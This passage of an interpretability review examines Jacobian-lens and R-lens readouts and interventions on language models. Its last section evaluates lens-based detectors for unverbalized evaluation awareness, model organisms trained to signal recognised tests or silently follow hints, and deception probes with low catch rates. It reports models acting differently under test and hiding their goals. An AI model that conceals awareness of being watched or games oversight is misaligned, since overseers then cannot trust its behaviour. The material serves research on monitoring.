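However, the review also reports the Anthropic researchers' impression that even the restricted version gave better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers. A test that accepts a hit at any layer would miss this advantage, because the intermediate concept is often still present in late layers, where the logit lens can find it.

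Yan and colleagues tried a similar split on Qwen3-8B, with lenses fitted on 200 texts. They scored each lens by the average number of layer and position combinations at which an intermediate is in the lens's top ten.

| Set | All positions | Current only | Future only | Strongest 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 | 6.36 |
| Multi-hop | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 | 16.35 |
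| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 | 48.40 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 | 17.36 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 | 21.13 |
| Typo | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 | 19.03 |
| Overall | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 | 22.14 |

Overall, the lens that uses only the current position scores 91% as high as the full lens, and the lens that uses only future positions scores 80% as high. Only the multi-hop set matches the review's account. On that set, the future-only lens does as well as the full lens, and the current-only lens scores a fifth lower. The pattern reverses on the order-of-operations set, where the future-only lens scores half as high as the full lens.

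These figures complicate the review's argument but don't refute it. They don't include the logit lens, so we can't tell how much of the current-only score that simpler method would have achieved. The score is also higher when a concept stays visible across many layers and positions, whereas pass@$k$ only requires it to appear once.

The last column comes from a lens that uses only the position pairs with the largest Jacobians. Keeping the top 10% of pairs worked about as well as keeping 20%, while keeping 1% did worse than using every pair. Yan and colleagues, who describe the work as still in progress, conclude that the weaker pairs mostly add noise. But this gain, too, is in a count that doesn't penalize a lens for showing a concept where it doesn't belong, and the multi-hop score did not improve.

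How much the J-lens adds also depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests models that apply the same layers repeatedly, with the request to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle depth in one model, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens shows fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already shows the right word weakly at every depth, and the J-lens shows it more strongly. The researchers chose these readouts to illustrate each model's pattern, so the size of the difference is not typical.

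### Are the early layers empty?

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens's lists are mostly noise. The excess kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest, stays near zero there. The Anthropic researchers leave two explanations open. The early layers may have no linearly accessible content that the model could put into words and that matters for its later computation, or they may have such content and the J-lens fails to show it.

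In one experiment, they looked for a change at the same depth without using the J-lens. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the two unmixed activations. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly along the line as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, where the J-lens lists become meaningful, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other.

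The model's processing therefore changes at around this depth, although the transition had been sharpening since about layer 21. But the result doesn't show that earlier layers lack information about the countries, since an activation that is 60% Spain and 40% Italy contains information about both. With an unmixed country name, the J-lens began to show the country a few layers into the model, although it was only recovering a word from the prompt.

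### The R-lens

The R-lens is an attempt to get better readouts from early layers. Its developers suspected that errors build up as the backward pass goes through more layers, so they changed the rules of the backward pass and left everything else in the J-lens recipe alone. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, researchers introduced in 2015 for image classifiers and other models. Its guiding principle is conservation: the relevance assigned to a layer's inputs should add up to the relevance of its output. The R-lens has three rules:

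1. Treat the scale in each normalisation step as a constant.
2. Replace the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For SiLU, this ratio is $\sigma(x)$.
3. Where a gated MLP multiplies two branches, give each branch half the gradient.

Attention keeps its ordinary gradient. In mixture-of-experts models, the developers also hold the router's choices fixed.

Take a gated MLP with output $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, so that the output is 5.28.

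| | Coefficient for $g$ | Coefficient for $u$ | Coefficients times inputs, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 3.27 | 1.76 | 11.83 |
| R-lens rules | 1.32 | 0.88 | 5.28 |

The R-lens coefficients add up to the actual output, while the derivatives add up to more than twice as much. This matters because a lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation. Multiplying the activation by an MLP block's ordinary Jacobian returns the block's input, whereas using the matrix built with the three rules returns the block's true output, provided the MLP has no bias terms. The R-lens keeps this property only approximately because it averages over contexts, but the property still gives some reason to expect better readouts.

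The developers tested the R-lens on five of the six types of prompt, leaving out order of operations. They averaged pass@10 over layers, so a lens scores higher if it finds a concept early. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest standard model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on all the others, and its lead grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. For some mixture-of-experts models, the developers also tried several multipliers for the output of an expert that is always active. The standard J-lens has no such setting, so tuning may account for part of the gain on those models.

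In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, and the J-lens from layer 14. In a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, "basketball" appeared at the token "Jordan" at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens didn't show it at that token in any layer. These are actual layer numbers, not percentages.

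In separate tests on the middle layers, Gong and colleagues found that Concept Lens put 15.2 to 24.2 percentage points more of the intermediate concepts in its top ten when it used the R-lens instead of the J-lens. When they supplied the right concept as a candidate, however, the R-lens version did better on only two of the five models, so most of its lead came from better first-token clues.

### What the R-lens shows about early layers

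The R-lens's developers conclude that early layers contain content the model could put into words, since otherwise their lens would have recovered nothing. The readouts do show that a linear map can extract relevant words from these layers, so a noisy J-lens list is poor evidence that an activation holds nothing of interest.

These early readouts don't show that the model has computed those words or will use them. "Sushi" is closely associated with Japan, so a lens that listed words associated with the current token would show "Japan" before the model had retrieved any information. Some of the R-lens's other early readouts look like such associations, including "fifth" after "fourth" and the Chinese for "of color" after "color". One could test this by putting "sushi" in prompts where its country of origin is irrelevant and checking whether "Japan" appears just as early.

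The developers also trained linear probes to tell ten concepts apart, such as ten famous athletes, and used the earliest layer where the probes were almost perfectly accurate as a rough limit on how early a lens could succeed. The R-lens came much closer to this limit than the J-lens. But a probe can tell athletes apart by their names alone, so its success doesn't mean the model has retrieved their sports. The developers put little weight on the limit, and for landmarks the R-lens succeeded at an earlier layer.

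The altered gradient also makes a readout harder to interpret. A J-lens score has a causal meaning, at least on average and for small changes, because the J-lens matrix consists of derivatives of the model. The R-lens matrix uses the altered gradient instead, so its scores lack that meaning. In the gated MLP above, raising $u$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.176, but the R-lens coefficient predicts 0.088. A word near the top of an R-lens list might therefore come from a direction that the later layers barely respond to. Anthropic's first explanation was that early layers lack content that is both accessible and causally relevant. The readouts are evidence only about whether the content is accessible, and the developers' ablation tests are better evidence about whether it is causally relevant.

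### A scaling factor that changes the picture

The geometry of the J-lens vectors is also evidence for a distinct early stage. The Anthropic researchers compared the pattern of similarities among token vectors at different layers and found three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle section and a short final one. An exploratory analysis of the base model Gemma-4-31B shows how much this kind of division can depend on a technical choice. Its author describes the analysis as perhaps 30% finished.

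The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the unembedding. In Gemma-4-31B these gains are so uneven that some directions shrink about thirty times more than others. Suppose a change in an early activation moves one final coordinate by 1 and another by 15, and their gains are 1 and 1/30. The second coordinate looks far more important before the gains are applied, but the unembedding receives 1 from the first and 0.5 from the second. Leaving the gains out made a few directions seem to account for nearly all of the early layers' influence, although steering along them had little effect. Including the gains, or removing just the eight most extreme coordinates, produced blocks like those in the Anthropic paper, with the early block ending at layer 25.

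Even then, the strongest early directions mostly added tiny amounts to the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the author's text sample. Measuring influence by the size of the logit change counts those tokens as much as common ones. The author concludes that the similarity among Gemma's early layers is an artefact of this measure, and suspects the same is true of Anthropic's models but cannot check.

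The lists of tokens do not have the first problem, because a lens applies the full normalisation, including the gains, before unembedding. Gong and colleagues also include the gains in their token vectors, but the Anthropic definition, $W_U J_\ell$, omits them unless $W_U$ already contains them. Missing gains would not explain the near-zero kurtosis in Sonnet's early layers, because it comes from the readouts. The blocks are less certain, and they also depend on the lens. On Qwen3.6 27B, the R-lens's developers found two or three blocks with their method and four or five with the J-lens.

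## Intervening along the directions a lens supplies

A lens ranks "Mars" first when the activation best matches the lens's direction for "Mars". The later layers may use a different direction for the planet, one that only partly overlaps with the lens's. To test this, researchers edit the activation along the lens's direction and run the real later layers on the result, including their attention and nonlinearities.

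### Steering, ablation and swaps

The simplest edit, steering, adds a multiple of a token's vector $v$ to the activation. Ablation removes whatever the activation $h$ has along that vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

A swap exchanges one concept for another. Let $v_s$ be the vector of the source concept, such as "spider", and $v_t$ that of the target, such as "ant". With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes two coordinates, exchanges them and writes the result back:

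$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse corrects for overlap between the vectors. For example, take $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.6, 0.8, 5)$. The dot products of $h$ with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, but the coordinates are 3 and 1, because $h$ equals $3v_s + v_t$ plus a part perpendicular to both. After the swap, $h'$ is $(2.8, 2.4, 5)$, and the perpendicular part has not changed.

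Multiplying out the formula gives

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

so the size of the edit depends on how much more active the source is than the target. If the source is barely active, the swap hardly changes anything.

The Jacobian lens gives a mathematical reason to expect these edits to work. Averaged over contexts, a small edit $\delta$ changes a token's score by $v^\top\delta$ before the final normalisation rescales it. Among edits of a given length, one along $v$ increases this average score the most. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) therefore calls the averaged vector $v$ the exact steepest first-order steering direction. This guarantee covers only small edits and the token's own score, whereas the experiments make large edits and often measure a different word.

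### Ablation results for four lenses

The Anthropic researchers compared the lenses on multi-hop prompts, such as the one about the colour of the fourth planet. Ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the expected new answer more often in all three Claude models tested. Holding attention fixed while computing the Jacobians made little difference to readouts but sometimes increased the effect of ablation.

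The swap comparison is more informative than the ablation comparison because a successful swap has to produce one particular answer. The ablation comparison uses KL divergence, which counts any change in the output, including damage. The ablations may also differ in size, since each removes the activation's entire component along its direction.

Ablating the logit lens's and tuned lens's directions had about half the effect of ablating the J-lens's, so Barez and colleagues' claim that the first two are largely useless for interventions is too strong. The Anthropic paper also cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who redirected multi-hop answers by patching along directions decoded with the logit lens.

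The R-lens's developers ran their own ablations on 30 multi-hop questions. They removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers per question before and after the edit, and a small language model graded the answers.

| Models | Ablation in the first half of layers | Ablation in all layers |
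|---|---|---|
| Two smaller mixture-of-experts models | No clear R-lens advantage | R-lens directions lower accuracy most |
| All other models tested | R-lens directions lower accuracy most | R-lens directions lower accuracy most |

Ablating R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than ablating J-lens or logit-lens directions, and the difference was especially clear on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is surprising because the R-lens matrix does not contain the model's true derivatives. One possible reason is that ablation is a large edit. The R-lens's coefficient for SiLU is the average slope between zero and the current input, which may describe removing a component better than the slope at one point does. But a fall in accuracy shows only that the model lost the right answer. A swap test would show whether R-lens directions can also make the model give a chosen different answer.

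### Making the model name something else

In the most direct swap experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses an item from a category such as sports and then names it. The researchers swap the J-lens vector for that item ("Soccer") with the vector for a target item ("Rugby") at every token position. They pick targets that are not among the model's ten most likely outputs. Across fourteen categories, the swap moves the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

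To see whether other directions for the same concept work as well, they built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which is a nonnegative combination of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

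| Vectors swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | Not applicable | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, the remainder's 5% fell to zero.

This contrast is less striking than it looks because the researchers rescaled all the edits to the same length. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling strengthened it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore compares the components' effects per unit of length, not their contributions to a natural activation.

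The fitting procedure also leaves the remainder nearly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors it used. If those include the vector for the concept's own word, the linear surrogate predicts that the remainder will barely affect that word. The 5% therefore matches the surrogate's prediction, so the surrogate has effect agreement here, but the result is weak evidence about whether the model reasons with the J-space component.

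### Does the edit just push the model to say a word?

J-lens vectors come from derivatives of word scores, so an edit along one of them might only make that word more likely. The strongest evidence against this comes from prompts where the swapped concept and the final answer are different words. When a prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, with replacement concepts drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the matching answer the top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

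The "ant" vector might still contain a little of "6". If so, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers directly should begin to work at the same depth. In Sonnet, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In the invited review's replication on Qwen3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

Arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because the same number can replace different intermediates. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, swapping 42 for 63 made Sonnet favour 70, which is $63 + 7$. Swapping 21 for 63 made it favour 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. A fixed association between "63" and one answer can't produce both results. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70, which is $21 \times 3 + 7$. Swapping either 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently doesn't depend on their J-lens vectors.

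An experiment that did not use the J-lens vectors confirmed the depths at which these intermediates matter. In Opus 4.5, the researchers averaged activations over prompts in which an intermediate had a given value, then added the difference between two such averages at a single layer. Changing 21 flipped the answer only around layer 71 (again as a percentage of depth), changing 42 only around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens shows the three numbers at the same depths.

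Ablating a word's vector can also make the model say that word more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the vector simply pushed the model towards the word. In one experiment, a sentence implies France without naming it, and the model is asked to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers ablated the "France" vector on 63 such items. In late layers (75 to 92), this made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. In earlier layers (38 to 54), it had little effect when the model was asked for the country described, but made the model wrongly say "France" about five times as often when it was asked for a different one. The vector in the earlier layers seems to help the model avoid the word. Ablating another concept from the same category, with an edit of the same size, had a smaller effect.

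The researchers repeated the comparison of components on 90 two-step prompts. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different clues, then split the resulting vector as before. Its J-space component accounted for 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that component changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, compared with 60% for the plain J-lens vectors and 28% for the remainder. The measured answer here is a different word from the intermediate, so the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee the gap between the J-space component and the remainder.

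Holding the J-lens coordinates at their original values reduced the remainder's success rate from 28% to 6%. The researchers conclude that the remainder works mainly by making later layers write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the coordinates also keeps the old concept active in every layer. The model then receives two conflicting signals, and the result may only show which one is stronger.

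### When swaps fail

The researchers also tested the same swap under different questions. With "France" swapped for "China", prompts about France's capital, language and continent should all yield China's. The full set covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and 12 pairs for each category. The expected answer ranked first in only 76 of the 192 swaps, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the edit.

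Of the 76 successful interventions, 42 came from the 48 trials with countries. Interventions on months sometimes succeeded, those on animals rarely did, and all 48 on number words failed. After most failures, the model still gave the original answer, and the target's answer ranked lower.

Swaps failed mainly where the source concept's vector had a low cosine similarity with the activation before the edit. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words. Some failures may have a simpler explanation: the swap formula makes the edit small when $c_s$ is small, so the activation may not have changed enough. Doubling the edit would help in such cases, as it did for 25 more swaps overall. Testing edits of fixed length would distinguish failures where the edit was too small from those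 where its direction was wrong.

On 112 pairs of intermediates, J-lens swaps were also much less successful when the concept took more than one token, but template-lens swaps were not. For example, when the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens has vectors only for the first fragments of those names.

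A swap can also fail because the task doesn't use the concept in that form. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in both kinds of task. A correct readout therefore doesn't show that the model is using that representation for the task.

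### Errors in the direction

According to the invited review, errors in a lens vector should matter more for interventions than for readouts. Suppose the model stores a concept along a unit vector $u$ with strength 1, and the lens supplies a unit vector $v$ whose cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.8. Ablating $v$ leaves 36% of the concept and adds an unrelated component of size 0.48. Removing all of the concept requires subtracting $1.25v$, which raises the unrelated component to 0.75. A readout with the same vector would still give 80% of the correct score.

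Doubling the edit in the 192 swaps raised the number of successes, so at that size the stronger edit helped more than the added error hurt. Larger edits still need a check for general damage. To check for this, the Anthropic researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, sparing words that the model was likely to output anyway. With the widest range, accuracy on multi-hop questions fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text hardly changed, so the edit had not simply broken the model.

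The ablation also harmed tasks other than multi-step reasoning. Performance on translation, summarisation and trivia questions without multiple-choice options fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which fits the view that the ablation removes intermediate results.

### How outputs respond as the edit grows

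A Jacobian describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, but a swap makes a large change to the activation. Some of the best evidence about intermediate changes comes from experiments that move an activation gradually and record the output.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took activations $A$ and $B$ from two prompts, at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

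For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For similar prompts, such as two about a cloud of "dust" or "mist" from an old book, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the activation space contains stable regions with sharp boundaries. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In randomly initialised models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

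Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign, yet the output usually crossed only one visible boundary, so the jumps don't come from a single neuron switching on or off. A linear surrogate can therefore stay accurate while many gates switch, then fail within a short distance.

If the activation starts in a flat region, such as where an attention weight is saturated, the derivative there misses most of the jump that comes from crossing a boundary. At a boundary, the derivative is so steep that it overstates the remaining change. Averaging the derivatives over contexts mixes these slopes, so the resulting matrix may still point towards the right boundary, but its entries don't necessarily give the size of the effect of crossing it.

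Swaps along J-lens vectors mostly test whether the lens supplies the right direction. A swap succeeds if the expected answer ranks first, and the size of the edit is set by the activation's own coordinates rather than by a predicted change in the output. A 70% success rate is therefore good evidence about the direction, but it doesn't show whether the J-lens can predict how much any score will change.

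Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the flat areas in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\,\|a\|\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions and fitted a curve to the breaking angles. Its exponent $p$ is 2 if a mixture breaks through as easily as either pure direction, after adjusting for how sensitive each one is. It is larger if the model responds more to the pure directions.

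| Directions, in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ |
|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that contrast in one concept | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised to change later activations (MELBO) | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components of activations | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

If a linear surrogate replaces the later layers with a matrix $M$, an edit $\delta$ moves the output by a squared distance of $\delta^\top M^\top M\delta$. The edits that reach a given threshold then form an ellipse, and $p$ is 2 when the two directions move the output in perpendicular ways. Values consistently above 2 for meaningful directions suggest a departure from linearity that no choice of $M$ would remove. But the departure is modest. At $p = 2.3$, the median for the contrasting prompts, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive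 directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. The flat response to small edits is a much bigger problem for a linear map.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the pattern as error correction, in which the model suppresses small disturbances but responds to real features. They acknowledge that the flat areas could instead reflect general robustness, or later layers tending to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones. In each case, a small edit in the right direction can have almost no effect.

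The linear range probably depends on the layer and the model. Both studies mainly edited activations after the first few layers, where the J-lens's readouts are mostly noise. When Janiak and colleagues edited layer 7 of the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B instead, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle. They also found that Gemma was an exception, although the later study observed flat areas in Gemma-2-9B. Repeating these measurements along J-lens vectors in the middle layers, where researchers make most of their swaps, would show how large an edit can be before the linear prediction fails.

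## Using lens readouts to detect what a model does not say

An auditor who suspects that a model has recognised a test or is hiding a goal has to check the suspicion against a readout, because the model's own words are a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

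A model can still behave differently in tests after mentions of evaluation are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write Python type hints more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled one model's reasoning until no mention of evaluation was detected, and a gap of 7 percentage points between tests and deployment remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

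Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Two words as a test for evaluation awareness

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a simple detector. At a given position, it averages the J-lens log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation", subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averages the result over the middle layers.

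The Anthropic researchers applied the J-lens at the start of assistant turns in automated audits of Opus 4.6. To label the positions, they used natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which decode an activation into a text description. A language model then judged whether the description mentioned a test that the output did not. This procedure flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The J-lens score distinguished these from 594 unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853.

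That figure measures agreement between two ways of reading the same activations, and either could be wrong. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* treats the agreement as some corroboration, but notes that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* also gives some reason to doubt NLAs in general. It tested whether open-weight NLAs reveal the steps a model takes to solve a maths problem in one forward pass, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably". Anthropic's NLAs may be better, and a suspicion of being tested may be easier to describe than arithmetic.

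Three further checks didn't rely on NLA labels. Steering the model towards "test" or "ordinary conversation" moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluation suites tried. Rewriting prompts to look like real usage lowered the average score on all 11 suites, significantly on eight. However, the rewriting also removed artificial details from the text, and the lens may respond to those details whether or not the model has inferred anything from them. The comparison with real usage was less clear, with 12 of 16 evaluation suites scoring above Claude Code sessions and only 10 above Claude.ai conversations. The researchers call the detector a proof of concept and note that "fictional" could also appear in a conversation about novels.

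### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues wanted labels that didn't come from another interpretability tool, so they built a model organism, which is a model trained to have the property under study. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation.

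The model learned to use the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers had another model cut those passages from the reasoning, then trained the first model to prefer the edited versions. They also made preference pairs in which the rejected answer either lacked the sign on an evaluation prompt or included it on an ordinary one.

When its system prompt identified it as an X100 model, the organism used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and on 14.8% of real user conversations from WildChat. Telling it that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. Telling it that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%. Its use of the sign therefore depends on whether the prompt describes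 the interaction as an evaluation, as well as on the format of the question.

Still, the label captures only part of what "evaluation awareness" usually means. The sign was more common on prompts where the original Qwen model's output said that the question looked like a test item (a Kendall correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less common where Qwen's output suggested that the user intended to test it (−0.09). In one set of simulated workplace scenarios, the organism almost never used the sign, even when told that it was being evaluated. The label can therefore be wrong when the sign is missing.

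The researchers fitted all their detectors on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign meant. For the J-lens, they used several groups of tokens:

- Anthropic's two words, with a recreated list of control words.
- One to three spellings of "evaluation", and the same number for "deployment".
- Longer lists, with words such as "benchmark", "graded" and "placeholder" for evaluation, and "customer", "production" and "genuine" for deployment.

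The researchers scored each group's log-probability, either alone or minus that of the controls, and also scored evaluation minus deployment. This gave 22 readouts, each averaged over layers 24 to 58 of 64. They fixed that range in advance by converting the depths where Anthropic had found meaningful readouts. They tested 11 positions, from the start of the user's message to early in the response, and used only activations from before the sign appeared.

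The best position was just before the model began reasoning. The table gives AUC values at that position for two J-lens readouts, the best of ten linear probes (classifiers trained on activations), and an Activation Oracle (a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about an activation).

| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's words | J-lens, longer lists | Best probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
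| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably recovers the label, even though the organism relies on obvious cues. The J-lens's score of 0.717 is somewhat inflated because, although the layers were fixed in advance, the readout and position were chosen from 242 combinations by their score on the same labels. Anthropic's words, which came from earlier work, scored close to chance.

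The controls give further reasons for caution. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, before the model has seen the question, the longer lists score 0.975 on BBH and Anthropic's words score 0.022, almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. Both scores reflect only the difference between the two opening words. For the probes, the researchers also tried 12 neutral directions, choosing layers in the same way. The 95th percentile of their AUCs had a median of 0.692, higher than the best real probe. Random word lists would be a similar check on the J-lens.

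Some of the poor performance may come from randomness in the label. The researchers treat the label as stable because the overall rate of signs hardly changed across eight samples of the same prompts, but that rate can stay steady even when the labels of individual prompts change. If half the prompts had a 70% chance of producing the sign and half had a 30% chance, the overall rate would stay near 50%, yet a detector that ranked prompts by their exact chances would have an AUC of only 0.70. Reading later activations might avoid this problem if the outcome were settled during the reasoning, but on WildChat the longer lists scored between 0.48 and 0.55 through the middle of the reasoning.

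Training may also have linked test-like formats directly to the sign, without any step that the model could put into words as "evaluation". In that case, an empty J-lens readout would be accurate. The strong effect of the system prompt is evidence against this explanation, but only for prompts that state the setting outright.

The gap between 0.853 on Opus and 0.531 here could have several causes, including the different models and labels. The choice of words may also contribute, since "fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged audit better than an exam question. But this mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's words also did badly on EvalAwareBench and Triggers, where many cues come from artificial scenarios.

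### A model that silently follows hints

A reader's comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a preregistered test on a different hidden behaviour. The commenter applied a publicly released J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model organism that follows hints without saying so, with known labels for when it does this. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746, and a baseline that used only word frequencies in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

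For the control, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels of the hinted versions. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance and concludes that the lens did not produce false signs of concealment. But if the score is an AUC, the whole interval is above the chance level of 0.5, so the lens may be detecting something about the questions themselves. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the score was 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random passages of the same length. Some signal may remain without the reasoning, but the comment gives little evidence that the lens detects more than a careful reader of the transcript would.

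### False alarms when the hidden state is rare

A detector can have a respectable AUC even when most of its alarms are false. In the Opus audits, the NLAs flagged only 198 of the 94,000 positions, or about 0.2%. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 940 false alarms. If the scores for flagged and unflagged positions followed bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.853, that detector would catch about 40 of the flagged positions, so only about one alarm in 25 would be correct.

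Measurements from October 2026 show that other detectors can miss most cases at low false-positive rates. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on data unlike their training set. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 1.8% to 7.5% of cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared three methods on models that lied about their hidden goals, and each caught about 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

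None of these detectors is a J-lens, but the best J-lens readout on Donnelly and colleagues' labels has about the same AUC as the better deception probes in the first of these studies. There is little reason to expect it to have a much higher catch rate at a strict threshold.

### Finding leads for an auditor

False alarms matter less if an auditor uses each readout as a lead to check by other means. The invited reviewer considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The reviewer was particularly impressed by a case in which the lens indicated that the model had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection (an attempt to smuggle instructions into its input), an explanation the reviewer would not have thought of. Seeing evaluation-related words in the J-lens during a test would raise the reviewer's probability of unspoken awareness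 by a "moderate amount". The reviewer expects many false positives when the lens is used to monitor for hidden deception.

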